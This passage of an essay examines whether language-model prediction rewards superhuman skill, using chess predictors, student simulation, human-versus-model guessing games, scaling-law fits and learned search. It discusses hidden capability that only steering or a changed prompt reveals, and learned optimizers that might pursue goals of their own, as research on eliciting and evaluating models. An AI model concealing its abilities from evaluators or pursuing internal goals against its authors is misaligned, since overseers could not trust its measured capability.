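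The strongest version of Stockfish tested predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than weakened versions did, even though it played far better chess than those players. A weakened engine makes mistakes too, but they are different from a person's. Adding a search through possible continuations lowered Maia's prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives both players' ratings as input. The table shows the percentage of moves each system matched for three groups of players.

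| System | Weakest group | Middle group | Strongest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, weakest setting tested | 36.2 | 38.3 | 40.7 |
| Stockfish, strongest setting tested | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

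The engines predict strong players best, while each Maia network does best on players near the strength it learned from. Tang and colleagues also report perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave the same uncertainty. Maia-2 lowered it from 4.67 to 4.07, a drop in loss from about 2.2 to 2.0 bits per move.

Its successor Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, matched 57.1% of moves in a test on faster games. Maia-2 matched 52.0% in the same test, and GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to Maia-2 because it had trained on slower games and is given only the current position, while GPT-3.5 is given the earlier moves.

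These scores don't show how much better a predictor could do. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy seems to level off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players, and that enlarging the network helps several times more with strong players than with weak ones. They argue that weak play is easy to model but inconsistent, so most of the remaining error is irreducible. *Learning to Imitate with Less*, a 2025 paper on predicting individual players, makes the same point about amateurs, since even one player won't always make the same move in the same position. If this explanation is right, training on weak players' games gives little reward for chess knowledge beyond what current networks have.

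However, log loss can measure progress that accuracy doesn't. If a network raises its probability for the mistakes people actually make from 20% to 30%, but still gives another move the highest probability, its loss on each of those mistakes falls by 0.58 bits even though its accuracy doesn't change.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. In a test with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, the network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it was also given the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's score for the position. Accuracy was higher, at up to 76.9%, for predicting whether more than a tenth of all players facing a common position would blunder, perhaps because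 pooling many people's decisions removes some of the randomness.

### The same position with less time on the clock

Players in a hurry make more mistakes, and the record of the moves may not show how much time they had. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) found that people lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move with plenty of time left and 1.36 with less than 5% of their starting time left. They also trained two nearly identical networks of 23 million weights, giving only one the clock times, and used Stockfish to score moves drawn from each network's probabilities.

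The network without the clock played slightly worse than people who had plenty of time and better than people who had almost none. Its probabilities averaged over both situations. The network with the clock came close to human quality in both.

In a second test, Dziwniel and Lu changed only the clock information. On positions where the players were nearly out of time, people blundered 11.6% of the time, and the network with the true clock blundered 11.4% of the time. When they gave it the timing data of an unhurried game, its rate fell to 9.0%. The network without a clock blundered 9.5% of the time.

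The network's weights were the same for the 11.4% and the 9.0%, so it could play better than it did in time trouble. Anyone who saw only its time-trouble moves would have underestimated it. Even its better play shows only the ability of a person with time to think, because the false clock led it to predict such a person's moves.

### When the likeliest move beats every player

A model's samples also depend on its sampling temperature. At temperature one, the model draws each move with the probability it predicted. At a lower temperature τ, it raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one, which shifts probability toward the most likely moves. At temperatures close to zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

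Suppose a position has ten legal moves. Players choose the best one 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the other nine. A perfect predictor assigns the best move a probability of 40% and each of the others 6.7%. The table compares how often it then plays the best move here and in the position with the baited pawn, where 60% of players make the same mistake.

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
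|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 6% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature one, the model plays as well as the people it learned from. A low temperature removes their mistakes if those are scattered, but if most people make the same mistake in a position, the model will make it every time.

A predictor can play better than every player it learned from, even if none of them is good overall. Suppose three players are each perfect in a different phase of the game (opening, middlegame or endgame) and choose at random among ten moves in the other two. If the phases are equally common, each player finds the best move 40% of the time. A predictor that can't tell who is moving gives the best move a 40% probability in every phase, and when sampled at a low temperature it plays perfectly throughout.

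Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. They also prove that a perfect predictor sampled at temperature one can't outperform the best of the players it learned from, because its play is the average of theirs. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have produced any given move, and they say that without this assumption, a predictor that weighs the players differently might do better. Sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most likely move does.

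To test this, they trained transformers with 50 million weights on Lichess game records, using only games between players rated below a limit. The training data contained the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. If it failed to write a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

The model trained on games with a rating limit of 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 at a temperature of 0.001. By the usual formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93% against them. The model with a limit of 1300 reached about 1500. At a temperature of 1, the models didn't exceed the rating limits of their training games.

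Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. In games by the model with the 1000 limit, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. At the low temperature, the model played Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at temperature one. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until one mistake decides the game, and that averaging over many players removes mistakes they don't all make.

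The network can't simply count how often people chose each move, because most positions after about the sixteenth move appear only once in the data. It has to learn from similar positions which moves people tend to prefer. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* believed that the weaker Maia networks play much better than the people in their training games. If so, it is probably because Maia also plays the move it considers most likely.

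The third model, with a rating limit of 1500, didn't exceed it at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its training games were less varied. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors, because some of the better moves are beyond every 1500-rated player. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, players' choices did vary less when the rating limit was higher.

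That is weak evidence for their explanation, since it comes from three datasets and mostly from openings and endgames. Another possibility is that a network of this size, reading only move records, can't play much better than 1500 whatever data it trains on. The two successful models stopped at about that level too.

Zhang and colleagues found similar gains when general language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages at lower temperatures. They stress that the effect is "just denoising of errors" and not evidence of novel solutions beyond human experts. The ceiling argument in Nardo's post is therefore wrong about what a model's output can do, even if the model has learned only what people do on average. But lowering the temperature doesn't correct mistakes that most of the players share.

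### Changing a model's estimate of the player

A predictor that reads only the moves has to infer the player's strength, as it infers other facts about authors. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for this estimate inside two small transformers he had trained to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, with no information about the rules or ratings. The larger one, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest Stockfish level, rated at about 1300.

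Karvonen then fitted a simple linear formula to the network's internal values to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The formula was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% when fitted to the same network before training.

To check whether the network uses this information when it plays, he averaged its internal values separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. He then adjusted the network's values during play by adding or subtracting the difference between the two averages, and ran 5,000 games in each condition. Some of the games began after 20 random moves. The table gives the larger model's score against the weakest Stockfish level, with draws counted as half a win.

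| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Board after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The unchanged model played badly after the random moves. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like the play of two very weak players, so the model predicts more weak play. In support of this, his formula classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Adding the skill difference recovered much of the lost strength without further training, so the model could already play these positions better than its moves showed.

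The model's score after random moves was still well below the 69.6% it reached from the standard start, so unfamiliar positions may also have made the game harder for it. Karvonen reports the best results from several settings, which makes the size of the effect somewhat uncertain. On the standard board, adding skill raised the model's score by only about three points. He suggests that the model had little hidden ability to bring out because the average player in its training games, rated 1690, was stronger than the model.

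### Asking a strong model to be a weak student

Teachers and researchers who use language models as practice students often find it hard to keep them ignorant. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for people who learn by teaching a simulated beginner. If the beginner knows too much, these learners may stop explaining and checking, and just accept its answers. The paper's remedy, unlearning, removes knowledge from the model so that it really can't do the sums, unlike Yudkowsky's actress, who only plays someone who can't.

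Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *HACHIMI-II*. They argue that a model told to act as a weak student has to suppress what it knows, while a model told to predict a particular student can use that knowledge. It has to know the correct solution to judge where the student will depart from it. Their system summarises the student's earlier answers, predicts how the student will handle the next question, including any likely error, and then writes an answer constrained by that prediction.

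One example question asks for the average speed of a pupil who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The whole trip takes 50 minutes, so the answer is 12. The system predicted that the student answering the question would average the two speeds and write 12.5. Three versions of the same model that played the student all answered 12, but the real student got the question wrong.

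On a Brazilian school-leaving exam in science, students answered 39% of the questions correctly. When the model role-played these students, it scored about 82%; when it predicted their answers, those answers scored 38%. Role-play can also score too low, so too much knowledge doesn't explain all its failures. Chinese third-graders answered 83% of a set of mathematics questions correctly, but the role-played pupils scored only about 50%, while the predicted ones scored 83%.

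Matching the average is easier than predicting particular mistakes. Jiang and colleagues report that the system's predictions of right and wrong answers matched the real results on 75% of the Chinese questions, against at most 53% for role-play. But always predicting "right" would have matched on 83%. On the Brazilian exam the system matched on 63%, and always predicting "wrong" would have matched on about 61%. The system ordered the students fairly well by ability, and in tutoring conversations it reproduced real errors of the same kind 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best role-playing method. The results show that the framing of a request strongly affects how able a model appears, but they are only weak evidence that the model can predict which questions a student will get wrong.

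In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained models on wrong reasoning. They generated examples in which a misconception and a wrong answer must fit each other, so that one can be inferred from the other. Training on these examples made models better at giving the wrong answer that follows from a stated misconception, and at working out the misconception from a wrong answer. Such training teaches faulty rules like the one the child used for 52 − 27. A model can learn these rules whether or not it also does the sums correctly.

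Similarly, in *SWIM* (2026), models imitated the essays of strong students better than those of weak ones. A model trained on student essays made 84% fewer grammatical errors than real students when imitating a low level, but only 5% fewer at a high level. Models that were only prompted mostly imitated weak writing by adding spelling and capitalisation errors to very simple sentences.

A low sampling temperature can produce the same pattern even in a perfect predictor. Suppose that at each word a weak writer has a 90% chance of using the correct form and a 1% chance of making each of ten errors. At temperature one, the predictor makes an error in 10% of words. At 0.8, it makes one in only about 3.5%, because a lower temperature makes unlikely choices even less likely, and each particular error is unlikely. If a model's essays are too good for their supposed author, the cause may therefore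 be the temperature as well as gaps in what the model has learned.

### What each way of testing a model reveals

Two predictors could both give a 60% chance that a player of that strength takes the baited pawn, even if one has only learned how often such players grab undefended pawns and the other has worked out the trap. Sampling at temperature one would give the same distribution of moves from both, so no number of games played this way could distinguish them. Samples show how well a model predicts its authors. Human-level samples are what we would expect both from a model with human ability and from one with much more, so they don't favour either explanation.

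When a model always chooses the likeliest move, how well it plays depends on the players it learned from as much as on the model itself. If its play improves, the players' mistakes were scattered across different moves, and if it gets worse, they tended to make the same mistakes. Under this rule, both of the imaginary predictors would take the pawn.

Changing the supposed author, by entering a higher rating or more time on the clock, can bring out what the model has learned about better players, but only as far as it can predict them. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* speculated that a prompt could go further, for instance by announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, "that has been verified extensively". The model might then write a valid proof, even though no proof appeared in its training data. But most documents that announce such a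 proof are wrong, so a good predictor might write a plausible false proof even if it could find a valid one.

Asking a base model directly which move is best has a similar weakness. The model predicts what someone would answer, and on a beginners' forum that answer may well be to take the pawn.

Changing the model's internal values, as Karvonen did, gives stronger evidence when it succeeds. The added values contain no information about the position on the board, so the better moves must come from what the model already computes. When the change doesn't improve play, the model may lack the ability, or the researcher may have changed the wrong values. Further training that rewards winning can also bring out hidden ability, but it can teach new skills at the same time. A large gain after a little training suggests that the model already had most of the ability, while a gain after millions of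 games is weak evidence of what it knew before.

A researcher could also tell the two imaginary predictors apart without getting either to play well, by collecting new positions in similar-looking pairs. Both positions in a pair would have an undefended pawn, but taking it would be safe in one and lose the queen in the other. Strong players would take the pawn only when it is safe, and weak players would take it in both positions unless the trap is short. A predictor that has learned only the habit would give the capture the same probability in both positions. One that detects the trap would give it different probabilities for strong players, and for weak players only when the trap is short.

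## Ordinary web text: how strongly training rewards the hard tokens

Prime factors, hashes and chess traps make up a tiny part of the web. Most training text is news, product pages, forum posts and other ordinary writing, where the next token is usually a common word, a piece of a name or a comma. How strongly training rewards superhuman abilities therefore depends on how much they could reduce the loss on ordinary text.

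### People as predictors

In 1951 Claude Shannon used a guessing game to measure how well people predict English. A player saw the beginning of a text and guessed the next character until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. An exact copy of the player could recover the text from these numbers alone, so they contain all the information in the text. If a player needs one guess for 80% of characters, two for 10% and three for the other 10%, the entropy of the guess counts is 0.92 bits, so the text has at most that much entropy per character.

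Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the reader has seen the previous 100 characters. At 4.5 characters per token, that is 2.7 to 5.9 bits per token. The players in his guessing game were his wife Mary and the engineer Barnard Oliver, according to *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a forum post about a modern version of the game.

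*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) grew out of that post. Sixty players, some of them staff or advisers of the laboratory Redwood Research, read random passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They guessed the most likely next token, and the website showed them the real one after each guess. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data, though the forum post gave 49%, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million weights, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

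The players may have been at a disadvantage because many tokens are fragments of words, which people aren't used to guessing. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because the fragments had confused people or because the filter removed rare names, which models are better at guessing.

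Log loss scores the probability given to the real token, so naming the likeliest token is also a different task. In a second experiment, 54 people saw the start of a text and two candidate tokens, and estimated the probability that one of them was the real one by choosing from 11 values between 1% and 99%. Each answer implies how many times likelier one candidate is than the other, and the ratios between the real token and every alternative determine a person's probability for the real token. If only three tokens were possible, and someone thought the real one twice as likely as one alternative and four times as likely as the other, its probability would be 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%. Nobody can compare 50,000 tokens, so the researchers sampled alternatives from GPT-2 and corrected for the sampling. People did worse than every language model tested, including one with two layers and 14 million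 weights.

The second result is less certain than the first. The researchers had to assume that all players had the same probabilities in mind. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people are often bad at stating probabilities even when they have a good sense of what comes next. But the method also tends to underestimate any predictor's loss, by up to half a bit in a check with two models.

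An earlier claim that people predict text better than GPT-3 rested on an indirect estimate of human performance. A 2020 presentation gave people a perplexity of 12 against GPT-3's 20.5, where lower is better. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study that had asked people how human various sentences sounded and then extended a fitted curve far beyond its data. A fairer earlier comparison used a podcast transcript, on which a group of 50 people predicted 28% of next words correctly and GPT-2 predicted 36%.

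People's expectations about the next word may still be more detailed than their answers show. Psychologists measure how predictable a word is with the cloze task, in which volunteers fill in the next word of a sentence. Language models' probabilities predict the effort of reading a word better than these answers do, and Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, give three reasons. The task has low resolution, it doesn't separate words with similar meanings well, and it measures rare words badly. With 40 volunteers, for example, a word that one reader in a thousand would choose will usually get a probability of zero. Nair and Oh leave open whether people's expectations are as fine-grained as a model's.

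### Good predictions and bad writing

GPT-2 predicts web text better than people do, even though people write more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the tasks, since a writer needs only one reasonable continuation. A small model can predict better than people by learning how common each word is, how web pages arrange their headings and which surname usually follows a first name. These patterns don't help much with keeping a story consistent.

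Incoherence can add very little to the loss. Suppose that at one token in 50 a careful writer would avoid a contradiction, and a model gives 10% of its probability there to words that contradict something earlier. This adds 0.15 bits of loss at each such token, or 0.003 bits averaged over all tokens. But a text of 500 tokens has ten of these places, and a model generating one would avoid a contradiction at all ten only 35% of the time. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a model could beat people at prediction and still be poor at planning, and that its advantage may come partly from storing more general knowledge than a person can.

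Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has built a general objection on the way errors add up. Let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer off the set of correct continuations. If errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, the chance of writing a text without errors is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can write at a given reliability. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun was still making this argument in September 2025.

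Training gives some reason to expect this. During training, a model predicts from prefixes that other people wrote, but when it writes, its predictions also depend on its own earlier mistakes. Suppose it writes in a chess commentary that White has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board. That mistake is rare in chess books, so the model then has to continue a text unlike those it learned from.

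The formula's algebra is correct, and the dispute is about its two assumptions. LeCun called the first, independence, a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The second, that a model never recovers from an error, matters more. Suppose a model slips into error with probability 0.1% per token and, once in error, corrects itself with probability 2% per token. The share of tokens written in error then levels off at about 5%, however long the text gets. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) treats whether errors are permanent or recoverable as an empirical question about systems that check their work. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and revise it.

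LeCun's formula fits Pai and Xian's test well, because one wrong digit in the middle of a hash ruins the result. It fits poorly on tasks where reasoning models do better after working through a problem for thousands of tokens than when they answer at once, which couldn't happen if every extra token only added a risk of error.

The objection concerns writing, so it doesn't limit what a model can learn from prediction. It does show that a low average loss gives only a weak guarantee. At an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, Cao and Vempala's bound on a checker's advantage reaches 1 for windows of 2,000 tokens, and no advantage can be larger than 1, so the bound rules out nothing.

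### How low can the loss go?

If people aren't the limit, the entropy of the text is. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers train models of many sizes, plot their losses and estimate where the curve would level off. The usual formula, for a model with N weights trained on D tokens, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve to the measured losses. The last two terms shrink as models and datasets grow, leaving E. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls such a constant the irreducible loss and says that, under plausible assumptions, it estimates the entropy of the data.

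The best-known fit comes from a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models and named the resulting large model Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure, fitted the formula again, and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the Chinchilla data points twice, measuring the fitting error once on the losses and once on their logarithms.

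| Fit to the Chinchilla experiments | E (nats per token) | E (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 2.44 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 2.62 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, logarithms | 1.893 | 2.73 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, losses | 1.905 | 2.75 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by 0.31 bits, which is large compared with what is left to learn. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss 0.23 bits above E by the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, and 0.33 bits above E by the original formula.

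Curves that nearly coincide on the measured models can differ widely beyond them. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fit each of four published series of models at least as well as the curve the standard method returns. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series. Part of the difference arose because the standard method doesn't always find the best fit. But on artificial data, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

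Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that E is the entropy of the text. If the loss on a SHA-256 digest printed after its text stays the same as models grow, the fit counts that loss in E, though a perfect predictor would have no loss there. E therefore describes the loss that this kind of network approaches over the range of sizes tested. It may include the loss on tokens that take more than human ability to predict.

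Models also predict better when they have more earlier text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's game with four language models of between 1 and 8 billion weights. With 100 characters of context, the losses were within Shannon's bounds, but on web text they kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Shannon had thought the curve levelled off at around 100 characters. The loss on poems was higher and seemed to reach a plateau. A model can only give an upper bound on the entropy, so the plateau may reflect the models' limited ability to predict poetry rather than how predictable poetry is.

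### Which tokens carry the loss

An average loss of two or three bits per token roughly reflects many easy tokens and a few very hard ones, rather than moderate uncertainty about every token. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of five to ten bits, which the model had given probabilities between 3% and 0.1%. Scheibner and colleagues found that the share of near-certain tokens rose as the models read more of a document.

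A loss of eight bits on a token may come from an author's arbitrary choice or from something the model could have worked out. Tracking the loss during training can help distinguish the two. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) continued training a model with 1.1 billion weights on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on about 320,000 test tokens.

| Loss during the further training | Share of tokens |
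|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| High throughout | 11% |
| Rose | 12% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens gave the model something to learn. The researchers think the losses that stayed high probably reflect inherent uncertainty. Some may instead come from tokens that required calculations beyond a model of this size, since the loss would stay high in either case.

They then changed the training to favour tokens that seemed learnable. A reference model, trained on half a billion tokens of selected mathematics, scored every token. Training then used only the 60% of tokens where the main model's loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. The average score on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. For a model with 7 billion weights, the average went from 55.8% to 66.2%. The reference data included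 problems written by GPT models, which may have resembled the tests. Still, the gains suggest that much of ordinary training goes to tokens that teach the model little mathematics.

Michaud and colleagues propose a theory of why the average loss nevertheless falls smoothly. They suggest that prediction requires a very large number of separate skills and facts, and that a network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the kth skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then after the network has learned n skills, the remaining excess loss is proportional to 1/n^α. They tested the idea on artificial data that mixed 500 parity problems, some much more common than others. The network learned each problem suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

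On real text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes, as if many skills each helped a little. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of skills from a model of the data and suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the slope of the loss curve from how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. The prediction closely matched the measured curves. If these theories are roughly right, rare skills are still worth learning, but models learn them late.

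### What a rare hard token is worth

Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a hard problem, and working it out lowers a model's loss on that token by 10 bits, about the loss on an AIME answer the model can't find. This lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits per token. By the fit of Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 7 billion to 70 billion weights, with 20 training tokens per weight, lowers it by 0.29 bits, or 29,000 times as much. You couldn't tell from the average loss whether the model had learned to solve the hard problems.

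But a model can still learn from hard tokens that are too rare to change the average much. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens, so a kind of hard token that appears once in a million would appear up to 9 million times. With the million-token batches Lin and colleagues used, 63% of batches would contain at least one. Each one would also push the model's output scores about 100 times as hard as a word the model already gives 99% probability.

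Unpredictable tokens push on the weights as strongly as hard answers do. If 11% of tokens are permanently uncertain, there are 110,000 of them for each hard answer. Their pushes mostly cancel over many batches, while pushes from tokens that need the same skill add up. This happens slowly, and only if a small change in the weights improves those answers at least a little. As an earlier section explained, no small change does so for a hash.

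Capacity is also limited, so a network that learns one thing has less room for others. According to the same fit, adding one weight to a model with 70 billion weights lowers the loss by about 6 × 10⁻¹³ bits. A saving of 0.00001 bits therefore equals the gain from about 17 million extra weights, or 0.02% of the network. If a network can solve the hard problems with fewer weights than that, and training can find the solution, learning to solve them lowers the loss more than using those weights for something ordinary. For a model with 7 billion weights, the limit for the same saving is about 770,000 weights, so larger networks have more room for rare skills. This is only a rough guide, since it assumes that the network uses its weights efficiently and that the fit is right.

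Training also rewards the skills needed for hard answers on some other tokens. The shares and savings in the first three rows of this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Source of the saving | Share of tokens | Saving on each (bits) | Average saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard answer printed without its working | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Simple totals on receipts and in tables | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.0002 |
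| Words that a sense of quantity makes slightly likelier | 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Going from 7 to 70 billion weights | all | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Together, the two easier uses of arithmetic reward the skill 40 times as much as the hard answers do. By the time the hard answers matter, the network may already have most of the parts and need only to combine them. But simple totals don't teach it to combine several steps in one forward pass. Abilities that help a little on many pages, such as inferring what a writer knows, probably get much stronger direct rewards than solving competition problems does.

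### Are the last bits the deepest?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that predicting the next word forced GPT-3 to learn much more than ordinary relationships between words. It could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams without being trained specifically for those tasks. He argues that a model learns spelling, grammar and common phrases early because they help on nearly every page. What remains is harder, such as working out who the murderer is in a mystery or whether a proof works, so a small further drop in the loss could reflect a large gain in understanding.

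The sceptics accept that a perfect predictor would need such understanding, but deny that this tells us much about models anyone can build. *larger language models may disappoint you* quotes Gwern himself as having found the theoretical case "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". The post raises the possibility that most of the abilities we care about appear only in the last tiny reduction in loss before it reaches the entropy, a difference too small to measure without vastly larger test sets. More training would then produce them in theory but never in practice. Enthusiasts reply that GPT-3 was already meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, so at least some of the valuable abilities appear earlier.

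Even a very good predictor might not reveal what it has learned, as the chess experiments showed. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) suggests that language models probably contain many unstated discoveries, but that getting a model to state one might take a prompt with nearly enough information to derive it.

Experiments give some support to both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that on certain tasks, models perform no better than chance until their training loss falls below a threshold, and then begin to improve. A modest drop in loss can therefore matter a great deal, as Gwern would expect. But the paper also concludes that extrapolating from models with higher losses could not have predicted these abilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, performance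 on individual tasks may rise, level off or decline while the average loss falls smoothly.

According to the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 70 billion to 700 billion weights, with ten times as much text and so about a hundred times the computation, would lower the loss by another 0.13 bits and leave it 0.10 bits above E. If deep skills account for much of that 0.13 bits, training provides a real reward for learning them. But a larger network can also lower its loss by memorizing more surnames, product codes and opening hours, and the average loss doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from each.

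## A strong chess move, and whether predicting it requires search

A model may have to see more than a weak player saw to predict that player's mistake, and to predict a strong move it has to match the result of a long calculation that the game record leaves out. A human may think for a few minutes before a move, but a chess engine may examine millions of positions, and the web contains many games between engines. Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* uses such games as an example. If the training text includes games between copies of Stockfish, a model that plays superhuman chess has a lower loss on it than one that doesn't, even though a person put the games online.

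Unlike with a hash, partial skill lowers the loss when predicting a chess engine's move. In a position with 30 legal moves, a predictor that has learned only the rules has a loss of 4.9 bits. One that can narrow the choice to three equally good moves has a loss of 1.6 bits, and one that always finds the engine's move has a loss of zero. Almost all of the loss is reducible because the position, the program's version and its settings determine the engine's move, apart from the effects of small differences in timing.

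Nardo says the claim that a model has learned chess could mean two things. One is that a circuit in the model's weights works as a chess engine. The other is that someone could build a strong engine by telling the model it is reading a game between two Stockfish engines, giving it the moves so far, and playing whatever it predicts next. Good predictions would prove the second claim, but it is disputed whether they would also show that the network contains an engine.

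### From good predictions to search

Search is computation that generates several candidates, evaluates them and picks one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. The definition concerns what the system computes, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Two chess programs could play the same moves, one by examining continuations and the other by looking up answers in an enormous table, and only the first would be an optimizer.

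The argument that accurate prediction leads to search has three premises:

1. Predicting strong moves accurately requires knowing the consequences of the possible moves.
2. Knowing the consequences requires look-ahead, which means working out the positions that would follow.
3. Look-ahead over a wide enough range of problems is general-purpose search.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a network trained to play chess well "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search", assuming reasonable limits on computation. A tree search looks ahead by examining the possible moves, the replies to each move, the replies to those replies, and so on.

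People who accept the argument may have quite different conclusions in mind.

| Claim | What the network would do |
|---|---|
| Some look-ahead | Use a representation of a later move to choose the present one, at least in some positions |
| Search in one domain | Compare several lines of play in chess and choose the best |
| General-purpose search | Use the same procedure for chess, proofs, plots and travel plans |
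| Search for goals of its own | Look for outputs that serve an objective of the network, rather than the author's |

### The cost of looking ahead

In chess, a ply is a move by one side. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four plies ahead leads to 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. Engines examine far fewer, because once they find one reply that refutes a move, they can skip the other replies. If an engine always examined the best move first, it would need to evaluate only 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799 of the final positions. But an engine can only come close to this order if it can estimate well which moves are strong before searching them.

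A forward pass has much less room. Leela, the neural-network chess engine from the Maia experiments, contains a policy network that gives a probability to every legal move in one pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version with 15 layers and 109 million weights. This network treats each of the 64 squares like a token and keeps 768 numbers for each, so it passes 49,152 numbers from one layer to the next, or about one for every 16 of the 810,000 positions. It can't examine all those positions separately in one pass, though it could follow a few promising lines.

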